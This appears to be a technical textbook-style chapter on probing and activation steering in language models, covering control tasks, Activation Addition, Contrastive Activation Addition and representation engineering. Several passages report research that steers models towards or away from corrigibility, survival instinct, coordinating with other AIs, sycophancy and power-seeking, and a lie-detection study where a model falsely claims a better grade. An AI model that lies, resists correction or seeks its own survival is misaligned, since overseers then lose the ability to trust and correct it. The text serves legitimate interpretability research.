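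Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe is memorising words. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe on the relabelled dataset. Since the new labels have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can only succeed by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. If a probe scored 97% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, the 97% would be weak evidence that the activations encode grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than nonlinear probes of similar accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

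The control task also has weaknesses. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that this may make the task so easy that pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one method scored 74.48% on random labels. That would make it the least selective method compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

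A control should test for any shortcut that a probe seems likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it solve a task when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed these controls.

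A probe can have high selectivity without detecting the intended attribute if the dataset is confounded. In the earlier example, where the French texts are mostly about men, a probe that picks up gender would do well on the real labels and fail on random ones, so its selectivity would be high even though it had learned nothing about French. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the attribute, which is too strong a conclusion for such datasets.

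Gurnee and Tegmark worried about a confound of this kind in their map. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each country and no representation of latitude. A probe could add up these directions, each multiplied by its country's average latitude. It would then predict the same high value for every place in Norway and a value near zero for every place in Kenya. The predictions would look like a map, but the geography would come from the labels used to train the probe.

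To test whether a linear probe reads a real map from a model's activations, Gurnee and Tegmark trained it with one country left out at a time, then used it to locate places in that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location than the place itself. Chance would give 50%. In the largest model, the share was about 7% when the training data included the country and about 16% when it didn't. The probe usually put the missing country in roughly the right relative direction but at the wrong absolute position. Leaving out entire boroughs of New York raised the share from 26% to 43%, not far from chance, while leaving out a century of historical figures hardly mattered. They call the result weak evidence for a real map and note that directions for larger regions, such as continents, could still explain it.

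Testing a probe on new kinds of data is better than testing it on a random split, because a shortcut that works in one dataset will often fail in another. A probe can also fail when only the context changes. When Gurnee and Tegmark put ten random tokens in front of a place name, they were surprised to find that their probe's predictions became noticeably worse.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured this effect of context in 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters, some released as late as 2025. They compared a word's activation in a neutral prompt with its activation in prompts about, for example, its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. The shifts typically pointed about 40 to 50 degrees away from their average direction. Unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees away, so the shifts were partly shared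 across words and partly specific to each word. Moving a probe's threshold can correct for the shared part, but not for the part that differs from word to word.

The study's results on transfer between models are more encouraging. Hu and colleagues calculated how similar each pair of concepts was within one model, then compared the pattern of similarities with the pattern in another model. At matching depths, the agreement was above 0.7 out of 1 for most pairs of models. They trained no probes, and their measure ignores rotations, so this isn't evidence that any particular attribute has a direction. But the agreement makes it less likely that the structure found in one model is an accident of its training.

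### Information the model may not use

A probe can pass all of these checks and still read information that later layers don't use, as probably happened with the risky choices in the Gemma model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that in the first Othello study, nonlinear probes classified about 74% of squares correctly even in a network with random weights. That network couldn't play Othello, so it wasn't using the board information. The probes worked because enough information about the moves had survived the random layers.

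To find out whether Llama-2 uses the features their probes had read, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found some that track location or date, which they consider very strong evidence that the model uses these features. This is better evidence than a probe's score, since nobody trained the neurons to match coordinates, but a neuron can respond to location without affecting the model's answers.

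A more direct test is to edit the activations along a direction and check whether the output changes to match, as researchers have also done with truth and sentiment. Nanda and colleagues did this in 1,000 Othello positions. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added the "mine" vector for that square to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most likely moves and counted the mistakes. The edit cut the average from 2.72 mistakes, when the network was still choosing moves for the original board, to 0.10. Adding the "empty" vector to erase a disc cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

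So the network uses these directions, though perhaps not for everything. In the second half of a game, the network often predicted all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules are enough once most squares are full. But editing the network's representation of the board changed its moves even late in the game, so it probably uses both the board representation and these simpler rules.

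## How does adding a difference of activations change what a model writes?

Activation Addition needs only two short prompts and no training, whereas Nanda and colleagues had to train a probe on thousands of labelled positions before they could edit the Othello board. Turner and colleagues' best-known example of Activation Addition uses the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate".

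### One pair of prompts

Suppose we want GPT-2-XL to continue "I hate you because" in a loving way. The method has five steps:

1. Split "Love" and "Hate" into tokens. If one prompt has fewer tokens than the other, add spaces to its end until the lengths match.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activation at every token position just before a chosen layer, here layer 6.
3. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, position by position.
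4. Multiply the differences by a steering coefficient, here 5.
5. Run the model on "I hate you because" up to layer 6, add the scaled differences to the activations of the first few tokens, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

At each edited position i, the activation z changes by

zᵢ → zᵢ + c(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the two prompts and c is the coefficient. The "steering vector" in this method is really a short row of vectors, one per token of the contrast pair. The first of them is always zero, because GPT-2-XL starts every text with the same marker. The first activation to change is therefore the one for "I".

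The model predicts its next word from the token "because". The edit reaches that token only indirectly, when the attention blocks from layer 6 onwards bring in information from "I". Turner and colleagues found that editing later positions steered the output more strongly, but that editing the last token of the prompt reliably broke its syntax, perhaps because this bypassed the attention step.

GPT-2-XL originally continued the sentence with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". After the difference of activations was added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". The paper prints the most striking of three attempts, so such examples show that the method can have this effect but not how often it does.

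When the researchers added the activations for "Love" without subtracting those for "Hate", the model went on insulting the reader. The "Love" activations also hold information unrelated to love, such as that the text has just begun and that its first word is capitalized. The "Hate" activations hold much of the same information, so subtracting them leaves a vector that is more specific to the difference between love and hate. For a topic such as weddings, the researchers subtracted the activations for blank spaces, so the second prompt doesn't have to be an opposite.

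### What the first tests found

The wedding vector gave the clearest result. Turner and colleagues added it at each layer of GPT-2-XL in turn and counted completions that contained a word such as "bride" or "married". At layer 6, the best layer, more than 90% did, compared with about 2% without the vector. A keyword count doesn't check whether the text makes sense, so they also measured the steered model's perplexity on existing sentences. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the actual words a higher probability. With the vector added at layer 16, perplexity was 0.875 times its normal value on sentences about weddings and 0.994 times on other sentences.

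Adding the vector has a different effect from adding a word to the prompt. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence lowered perplexity on wedding sentences about as much as the vector did, to 0.890 times normal, but it raised perplexity on other sentences to 1.132 times normal. The effect also differs from that of adding word embeddings. Adding the difference between the activations for "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20 makes GPT-2-XL write abusive text. Adding the difference between the two words' embeddings at that layer instead had little or no effect, so the steering depends on what the first 20 layers compute from the words.

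Vectors for other single-word topics had smaller effects. GPT-3.5 judged steered completions relevant to the topic 5–20% more often than unsteered ones, except for "art", where the vector didn't help.

The researchers then used "Love" minus "Hate" to reduce toxicity and change sentiment in two larger models, OPT with 6.7 billion parameters and LLaMA-3 with 8 billion. An automatic service scored toxicity, and a classifier judged whether the model had continued a film review with the opposite sentiment. Disfluency is the text's perplexity under a GPT-3 model, so a higher number means less natural text.

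| Test | Model | Score, unsteered → steered | Disfluency, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | OPT | 0.134 → 0.112 | 8.9 → 13.8 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | LLaMA-3 | 0.114 → 0.108 | 6.3 → 6.7 |
| Negative review, positive continuation | OPT | 44.5% → 56.4% | 9.4 → 21.0 |
| Negative review, positive continuation | LLaMA-3 | 41.7% → 66.9% | 6.1 → 15.2 |
| Positive review, negative continuation | OPT | 17.5% → 43.2% | 9.0 → 24.2 |
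| Positive review, negative continuation | LLaMA-3 | 13.8% → 26.8% | 5.8 → 8.6 |

Steering reduced toxicity modestly. It brought OPT's toxicity down to roughly the level of unsteered LLaMA-3, and lowered LLaMA-3's by about 5%. Sentiment changed much more, but the largest gain on LLaMA-3 also made disfluency 2.5 times as high. The wedding vector had almost no effect on GPT-2-XL's answers to general-knowledge questions.

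The researchers also reported failures. They tried to give GPT-2-XL a conditional instruction by subtracting "I can say goose" from a sentence about always following the word "goose" with a scream, but the model wrote gibberish about dying. They also searched for an hour for a vector that would make the model speak French and didn't find one. Some vectors that worked on GPT-2-XL failed on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-1. On GPT-2-XL, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France" produced text that sent the tower's visitors to the Vatican, but on Llama the text still sent them to Paris. The anger vector and a vector meant to stop the model from writing about people getting hurt also failed on Llama.

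So a single pair can work surprisingly well, but nobody could tell in advance which pairs would.

### Averaging over many pairs

Contrastive Activation Addition uses a dataset of pairs instead of a single pair. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Later work often cites the paper as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), using the first author's name on the conference version.

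Each contrast pair is a multiple-choice question with two possible answers. One question, for instance, proposes to make the model speak in more slang and asks if it consents. Answer A is yes and answer B is no. To study corrigibility, here meaning a willingness to accept changes, the researchers ran the model on the question followed by "A" and again on the question followed by "B". They recorded the activation at the answer letter both times and took the difference. The steering vector is the average over N questions:

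v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − h(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

where aᵢ⁺ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and aᵢ⁻ is the other letter. Unlike the row of vectors in Activation Addition, v is a single vector, and the program adds it at every token position after the user's prompt.

Averaging the differences across questions can cancel the effect of the answer's letter. Suppose a corrigible answer contributes (2, 0) to the difference, and the letter A instead of B contributes (0, 6). The difference is then (2, 6) for a question whose corrigible answer is A, and (2, −6) for one where it is B. A vector from either question alone would mostly push the model towards a letter, but the average of the two is (2, 0). This matters in practice because Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separated by letter, but separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers.

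Averaging also shrinks differences that vary at random from question to question, such as those due to the topic. With 400 independent pairs, their typical size falls to a twentieth of that in one pair. But averaging can't remove anything that always accompanies the behaviour. In the slang question, the corrigible answer also begins with "Yes". If that were true of the whole dataset, the vector would contain agreement as well as corrigibility.

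The researchers tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, with 50 held-out questions for each. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter version assigned to the answer showing the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
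| Preferring rewards now | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Adding the vector raised six of the seven behaviours. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, fell slightly whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the method steered all the behaviours consistently.

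Choosing a letter is different from writing an answer, so the researchers also asked open questions and had GPT-4 rate the replies on a ten-point scale. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding the vector raised the preference for immediate rewards from 1.65 to 4.38 and corrigibility from 2.82 to 4.70, but refusal stayed at 4.62. The sycophancy vector did work on the open questions. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the model with twice the vector added called this a great idea. With twice the vector subtracted, it explained why the diet was unhealthy.

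The vectors had little effect on general ability. The researchers measured this with MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, which they reduced to two options per question. The 13-billion-parameter model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63 without the vectors, and between 0.57 and 0.65 with various vectors added or subtracted.

### The arithmetic of strength

We can calculate an added vector's effect exactly at the end of the network. The output step scores each token by taking the dot product of the final activation with that token's output vector u. Adding αv to the final activation therefore raises the token's score by α(u · v). If the scores of all other tokens stay the same, the token's log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], rise by the same amount.

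Suppose the edit adds 2 to the log-odds of the word "wonderful", which has a probability of 10%. Its odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. Adding 2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e² ≈ 7.39, which gives 0.82, and odds of 0.82 correspond to a probability of 0.82/1.82, or about 45%. The same edit has very different effects on words that start out more or less likely:

| Probability before | After adding 2 | After adding 4 |
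|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 10% | 45% | 86% |
| 50% | 88% | 98% |

This calculation leaves out normalisation. A model like GPT-2-XL rescales the activation to a standard size before each attention and feed-forward block and before the output step. Lengthening the steering vector therefore also shrinks the rest of the activation. For example, if an activation has length 1 and we add a perpendicular vector of length 10, the sum has length about 10.05. Rescaling the sum to length 1 shrinks the original activation to about a tenth of its former size.

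At a coefficient of 1, the anger vector is roughly as long as the activations it is added to. Turner and colleagues used a coefficient of 10. They estimated that about 90% of the edited activation then came from the steering vector, and were surprised that the model still wrote sentences. One likely reason is that the edit covers only the first few positions, so the information at the other tokens remains.

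Even so, large coefficients eventually ruin the text. With a different wedding vector at a coefficient of 100, GPT-2-XL kept repeating the word "wedding" in broken sentences. Contrastive Activation Addition edits every new token, so it leaves fewer positions untouched. Panickssery and colleagues limited its strength after both GPT-4 and human readers found that larger multipliers made the writing worse. They suggest that editing fewer, better-chosen tokens might allow stronger steering for the same loss of quality.

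The steering depends on the vector's direction as well as its length. Turner and colleagues also added random vectors of the same length as the anger vector. At a coefficient of 1 these made no visible difference, and at 10 they noticeably changed the text but left it about as coherent as before. The random vectors changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, which suggests that the anger vector's effect is more targeted.

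The effect of an edit in the middle of the network is harder to predict because the remaining layers are not linear. Suppose a neuron in a later layer outputs max(0, r − 3), where r is the reading along the anger direction, and suppose r is 1 for the current text. Adding 1 to r leaves the output at 0, adding 3 raises it to 1, and adding 6 raises it to 4, so doubling the coefficient from 3 to 6 quadruples the output. The attention blocks are nonlinear too, since the edit can change how much each token draws on the others. The model's next word depends on thousands of such responses combined.

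The result also depends on where the activation started. In the toy example, even the smallest push affects a text with r = 3. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this a major limitation of Contrastive Activation Addition, which adds the same vector however much of the behaviour is already present, so the coefficient alone doesn't determine the outcome. An experiment by Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, suggests the problem is serious. They looked only at questions on which an unsteered Llama chat model already favoured the answer showing the behaviour. Adding the vector lowered the average probability of that answer for all seven behaviours they tested, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The vector still helped on average across all questions because it helped so much on the others.

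### Which layer and which token?

Researchers choose the layer by trying all of them. For Llama 2 Chat, Panickssery and colleagues got the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Im and Li also chose layer 13. They compared four places within each layer, and steering usually worked best in the residual stream after the layer's feed-forward block had added its output.

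Middle layers plausibly work best for two reasons. In early layers, the model may not yet have computed the attribute from the words, so there is little to record. In late layers, too little computation may remain to use the edit. Panickssery and colleagues found some evidence for the second reason by adding the vector from layer 13 at other layers. It worked even better at some earlier layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17, and they suspect that the model has already used the relevant information by then.

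The best layer may depend on the attribute too. On GPT-2-XL, the love vector worked best at layer 6, while Turner and colleagues added a vector for conspiracy theories at layer 23. A search over layers can mislead if it uses the same multiplier at every layer, because activation vectors generally grow longer from layer to layer. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that their search did this and that different layers might need different multipliers.

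Choosing the token at which to record activations also needs care. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) computed vectors from the difference in activations between prompts that look like a test and prompts that look like real use. A fixed position often landed on padding or the end-of-text marker, so the study set the position separately for each model, at the parenthesis that closes the chosen answer.

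### Other ways to compute the vector

Many datasets don't come in matched pairs. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common substitute, which is to subtract the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the examples that show the behaviour. This costs less than it seems to. If a fraction q of the examples show the behaviour, with mean μ⁺, and the rest have mean μ⁻, then

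μ⁺ − [qμ⁺ + (1 − q)μ⁻] = (1 − q)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

So the substitute has the same direction as the difference in means but is shorter. Without matched pairs, we lose the guarantee that the two groups are alike in other respects.

Another way to get a steering vector is to train a linear probe to tell the two groups apart and use its weights. As Braun notes, the probe is fitted to every example instead of just the two means, so its direction can separate the groups better. A third way, used in representation engineering, is to take the main direction along which the paired differences vary.

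Im and Li argue that the difference in means is the best choice. They look for the vector v that makes the average of

|h⁺ − h⁻ − v|²

as small as possible over all the pairs, so that adding v to the activation of a negative example lands as close as possible to its positive partner. The average difference always solves this problem, for the same reason that the mean of a list of numbers has the smallest average squared distance to them. But the proof is about distances between activations and doesn't mention the model's output. A vector could land a little further from the target and still change the text more, if later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others.

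They therefore compared the methods in practice, on the same layer of the same Llama chat model. For multiple-choice questions, they picked the best multiplier up to 3 for each method and measured the average probability of the answer showing the behaviour. For open questions, they used multipliers of 1 and −1, had GPT-4 rate the responses on a ten-point scale, and measured the gap between the ratings for the two multipliers.

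| Behaviour | Multiple choice: difference in means | Multiple choice: classifier | Multiple choice: main direction of differences | Open questions: difference in means | Open questions: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 68.9% | 41.7% | 46.7% | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7% | 79.5% | 64.3% | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| One-box tendency | 65.1% | 54.0% | 50.8% | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 87.5% | 79.2% | 64.5% | 0.40 | 0.00 |
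| Self-awareness | 64.9% | 40.3% | 36.2% | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7% | 43.1% | 54.5% | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 63.8% | 55.8% | 53.7% | 0.44 | 2.52 |

One-box tendency refers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. The difference in means did better than the classifier on all seven behaviours in the multiple-choice test. With open questions, the classifier did better on three of the seven, including corrigibility by a wide margin.

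The multiple-choice comparison may also be somewhat unfair. For corrigibility, Im and Li found that the classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to the difference in means but was much shorter. The third method's vectors always had length one. Because multipliers were capped at 3, both methods may have lost partly because the vectors they added were too small. Sadeghi and Becker matched the strengths and also found that the best steering vectors were close to the plain difference in means. The difference in means is therefore a good default, but its lead over a well-scaled classifier vector is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

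Other methods are meant for cases that the difference in means handles badly. A few unusual examples can distort a mean, so one method listed in *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses the geometric median, which is less sensitive to outliers. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) points out that the difference in means needs yes-or-no labels, so it can't use graded ones, such as ratings from 1 to 5. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) includes a method that trains a nonlinear predictor of the attribute, then takes the direction in which its predictions change most. That study scales every vector to length one, which helps keep the choice of direction separate from the choice of strength.

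Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, object that two groups can have the same mean but different spreads. Suppose the readings along some direction are −3 and 3 for texts with an attribute, and −1 and 1 for texts without it. Both means are 0, so the difference in means is 0. Taking absolute values first would give means of 3 and 1, a difference of 2.

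Their method uses a similar trick. It multiplies each activation z by a random matrix A to get a longer list of numbers and applies a function σ that shrinks the negative ones. It then computes the difference in means d in this larger space, adds αd there, and maps the result back:

z → A⁺σ⁻¹(σ(Az) + αd)

where A⁺ undoes the multiplication by A. Because σ treats positive and negative numbers differently, the same d can change two activations in different ways, so this is no longer one fixed vector for every text.

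Pham and colleagues report better control than existing methods on tests of truthfulness and on multiple-choice questions like those used in Contrastive Activation Addition. But their theory is about how well a direction separates the two groups, and better separation doesn't guarantee better steering.

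## What did representation engineering add?

In Activation Addition, researchers start from two prompts and look for a change in the output. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a broader programme in which researchers first learn to read a concept such as honesty from a model's activations, then use what they found to control the model's behaviour.

Zou and colleagues presented representation engineering as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network from the bottom up, in terms of neurons and the circuits that connect them. Representation engineering works from the top down. It studies representations, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, and leaves aside how individual neurons produce them. Zou and colleagues compare representation engineering to biology and mechanistic interpretability to chemistry, because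 living things are made of chemicals but biology isn't just applied chemistry.

They also argue that circuits can't fully explain neural networks, because some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers. This argument is weaker, since a network could also survive losing a circuit if others do the same job. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) say that the two fields overlap in practice.

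### Reading a concept

Representation engineering's basic method for reading concepts from a model is Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), named after brain scanning. Researchers choose texts and a task that bring out a concept, record the model's activations, and find a direction in them.

For a concept such as truthfulness, the task is a template that begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", gives a question with a possible answer, and ends "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The program records the activation at the last token, where the model is about to predict a word such as "high" or "low". When Zou and colleagues used LAT to judge which of two situations was happier, accuracy fell sharply if they left out the template.

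Honesty needs a different setup because it is something a model does, which Zou and colleagues call a function, rather than a property of a text it reads. They instruct the model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world, and put the same true statement after both instructions. They record the activation at each token of the statement, because a model being honest or dishonest has to be so throughout its reply. They then pair the two activations for each token.

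In both cases, the program subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and scales the difference to length one. The reading vector v is the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. To score a new text, we take the dot product of its activation with v. Between 5 and 128 pairs were usually enough.

### What the first component captures

Principal component analysis subtracts the average from the data before it looks for variation. If every difference ran from dishonest to honest, the average would be the shared part we want, and the subtraction would remove it. Zou and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of every other difference, so the average is close to zero and the shared part shows up as variation.

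Let D be a difference before any sign is reversed, and let δ be the average of all the D. With the signs alternating, the first principal component is approximately the vector v of length one that maximises

(v · δ)² + Var(v · D)

where Var(v · D) is the variance of the differences along v. The first term favours the difference in means. The second favours whatever else varies most from pair to pair, whether or not it has anything to do with honesty.

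For example, suppose the honest instruction always adds 2 along the first axis, while something unrelated randomly adds 3 or −3 along the second. The first axis scores 2² + 0 = 4 and the second scores 0 + 3² = 9, so the method picks the unrelated axis. The difference in means would still be close to (2, 0) with enough pairs. If better-matched pairs reduced the unrelated part to 1 or −1, the second axis would score 1 and the method would pick the honesty axis.

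To find a concept such as truthfulness, LAT by default pairs examples at random, without labels, and takes the differences between their activations. In every direction, the difference between two independent activations has twice the variance of a single activation. So, apart from the effect of scaling the differences to length one, LAT finds the direction along which activations vary most. That direction represents truthfulness only if the template and examples make truthfulness the largest source of variation.

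The first component often captures the intended concept, but not always. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of runs may score far below average because the few examples chosen differ in some superficial way, and the first component captures that difference. Better formulas can't fix every such problem. Bartoszcze and colleagues imagine a dataset for truthfulness that consists mostly of simple sentences, so that the vector pushes the model towards simple sentences instead of true ones. If the true examples are simpler than the false ones, the difference in means will also include simplicity.

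Wehner and colleagues found seven later papers that compared ways of computing a direction from two sets of activations. The difference in means performed best in six of them, while principal component analysis tended to do worse.

LAT also relies on some labels, although Zou and colleagues call it unsupervised. Like Burns and colleagues, they used labelled examples to decide which end of the direction meant "true", and also to choose the layer.

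### Truth on TruthfulQA

The main test of representation reading used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. In the multiple-choice version, the standard method picks the answer the model assigns the highest probability. Zou and colleagues also tried asking the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". LAT instead picks the answer with the highest reading along its truth direction.

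They found this direction from three sets of examples: 50 questions from a science exam dataset, five questions and answers written by one of the LLaMA models, and six sample questions that come with TruthfulQA, each with an added false answer. The table gives the accuracy for three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | Average |
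|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.0% | 35.9% | 29.9% | 32.3% |
| Heuristic | 32.2% | 50.3% | 59.2% | 47.2% |
| LAT, exam questions | 55.0% | 49.6% | 65.9% | 56.8% |
| LAT, model-written examples | 58.9% | 53.1% | 69.8% | 60.6% |
| LAT, sample questions | 58.2% | 54.2% | 69.8% | 60.7% |

The three sets of examples have little in common but gave similar results. This is good evidence that the activations contain information that separates true answers from popular falsehoods, and that a direction found on one kind of question can work on another. But LAT's advantage over asking the model varies a lot. At 13 billion parameters it was small at best, and with the exam questions LAT did slightly worse than the heuristic.

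Zou and colleagues distinguish a truthful model, which avoids false statements, from an honest one, which asserts what it believes. They attribute most of the low scores on standard evaluations to dishonesty, meaning that the model knowingly gives answers that conflict with its own concept of truth.

Much of the gap between the standard score and the LAT score may come from how the standard method asks the question. That method measures how probable a string of words is, and a familiar misconception can be probable simply because people repeat it so often. Asking the largest model for a rating instead nearly doubled its accuracy, from 29.9% to 59.2%, without using its activations.

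It is also unclear whether the direction represents truth or something close to it, such as the rating the model is about to give. Zou and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt in which the user says how truthful they think the answer is, with the opinion chosen at random. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of LAT at the last token fell from 53.9% to 37.9%. When they took the reading at the middle of the word "truthfulness" in the template instead, accuracy fell only from 52.4% to 51.8%. This suggests that the reading at the last token, the default position, partly follows the user's stated opinion, much as the CCS probes in Farquhar and colleagues' study learned Alice's opinion of a film.

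LAT also scored higher than CCS, averaging 82% against 69% on six other datasets. But Zou and colleagues took their CCS scores from the original CCS paper and used their own templates for LAT. Since Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and principal component analysis make similar predictions, the templates may account for much of the difference.

### Detecting lies

The honesty direction distinguished held-out examples with the honest instruction from those with the dishonest instruction with over 90% accuracy. The statement after the instruction was the same in both cases, so this measures whether the activations reveal the instruction, not whether the model is lying. Wehner and colleagues point out that a model trying to deceive people might respond to the instruction with a representation of "the human wants me to be honest", and the method would find a direction for that instead of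 for honesty.

Zou and colleagues therefore also tried situations that give the model a reason to lie without telling it to lie. Their lie detector adds up readings from the middle 20 layers at each token. In one scenario, a student with a D− has thrown away the teacher's gradebook, and the teacher asks everyone to report their own grade. The model at first reported the D−. When the prompt added that the student had to avoid a bad grade, the model claimed a B+, and the detector reacted more strongly.

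However, the detector also reacted to phrases where the model was only discussing a lie, such as "say that I did better". A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless text. Both detectors seem to respond partly to the topic, which would cause false alarms in conversations about lying or violence. These are individual examples, and Zou and colleagues leave a comprehensive evaluation to future work.

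They nevertheless claim progress on deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system pretends to share people's goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its own. They base this claim on their ability to influence whether a model lies. But making a model lie on request is much easier than finding deception that the model conceals. Wehner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Clymer and colleagues that tried and failed to uncover and steer deception.

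### Three ways to control a model

The simplest way to use a reading vector for control is to add it to the activations. Adding the honesty vector made a model correctly name the highest mountain after a prompt told it to lie, and subtracting the vector made it lie when it would otherwise have told the truth. This method requires almost no extra computation at inference time, but it adds the same vector for every input.

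A contrast vector is different for each input. The program runs the model on the same question and answer twice, once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer", and subtracts the activations:

v(x) = h(x, truthful) − h(x, untruthful)

The method then adds a multiple of the contrast vector v(x) while the model processes x without either instruction. Editing one layer changes the activations at every later layer, so a contrast vector computed in advance for a later layer may no longer match them. Zou and colleagues therefore edit the earliest chosen layer first, then recompute the vector for each later chosen layer before editing it. The extra passes more than triple the compute needed for inference.

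Their third method, Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA), moves this cost into training. It trains small additions to the model's weights, called adapters, until the model produces the edited activations by itself. For each input x, training reduces the distance

|h′(x) − (h(x) + αv(x))|

where h′ is the activation with the adapters and h is the activation of the original model. The adapters are small because they are low-rank, which means that each one is the product of two thin matrices. A weight matrix with 4,000 rows and columns has 16 million entries, but an adapter of rank 8 for that matrix needs only 64,000.

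Training the LoRRA adapters took 40 to 80 steps of 16 examples each, from a general instruction dataset unrelated to TruthfulQA. We can then merge the adapters into the model's weights so that they add no computation at inference time. But because LoRRA changes the weights, it isn't strictly activation engineering. It also needs a separate training run for each behaviour, and a merged adapter is harder to adjust between requests than a steering coefficient.

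Zou and colleagues compared all three methods on TruthfulQA using standard scoring. They included a variant of Activation Addition that takes the difference between the two instructions' activations at the last token.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0% | 35.9% | none |
| Activation Addition, variant | 33.7% | 38.8% | one addition at each edited layer |
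| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% | one addition at each edited layer |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% | over three times the inference compute |
| Adapters (LoRRA) | 42.3% | 47.5% | a short training run |

The contrast vector produced the largest gain, up to 18.1 percentage points. Prompting the model to be more truthful didn't raise the standard score, so the vector does more than repeat the instruction. One likely reason for its success is that it is computed while the model processes the answer being evaluated, so unlike a fixed vector, it can vary with whether that answer is true.

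The best result is limited evidence for semantic directions because it used a different vector for every input, which is compatible with a single honesty direction but doesn't require one. The fixed reading vector tests that idea more directly, and it added only 3.1 and 6.5 points.

LoRRA also affected behaviour over longer stretches of text. Zou and colleagues tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games in which players can often score well by acting immorally. Steering the 7-billion-parameter model away from immorality and power-seeking lowered its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0. Its average reward in the games barely changed, from 19.5 to 19.4. Steering towards these traits raised the immorality score to 110.0 in this model, but only from 96.6 to 97.6 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

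### Four grades of evidence

The programme's list of four kinds of experiment may be its most useful part for judging claims about directions. Each kind supports a different claim about the activity a reading method has identified.

| Experiment | What researchers do | What success supports |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | predict the concept from the activity | the activity goes with the concept |
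| Manipulation | strengthen or suppress the activity and compare the output with a baseline | the activity affects behaviour |
| Termination | remove the activity and measure how much performance drops | the activity is necessary |
| Recovery | remove the concept completely, then restore only this activity | the activity is sufficient |

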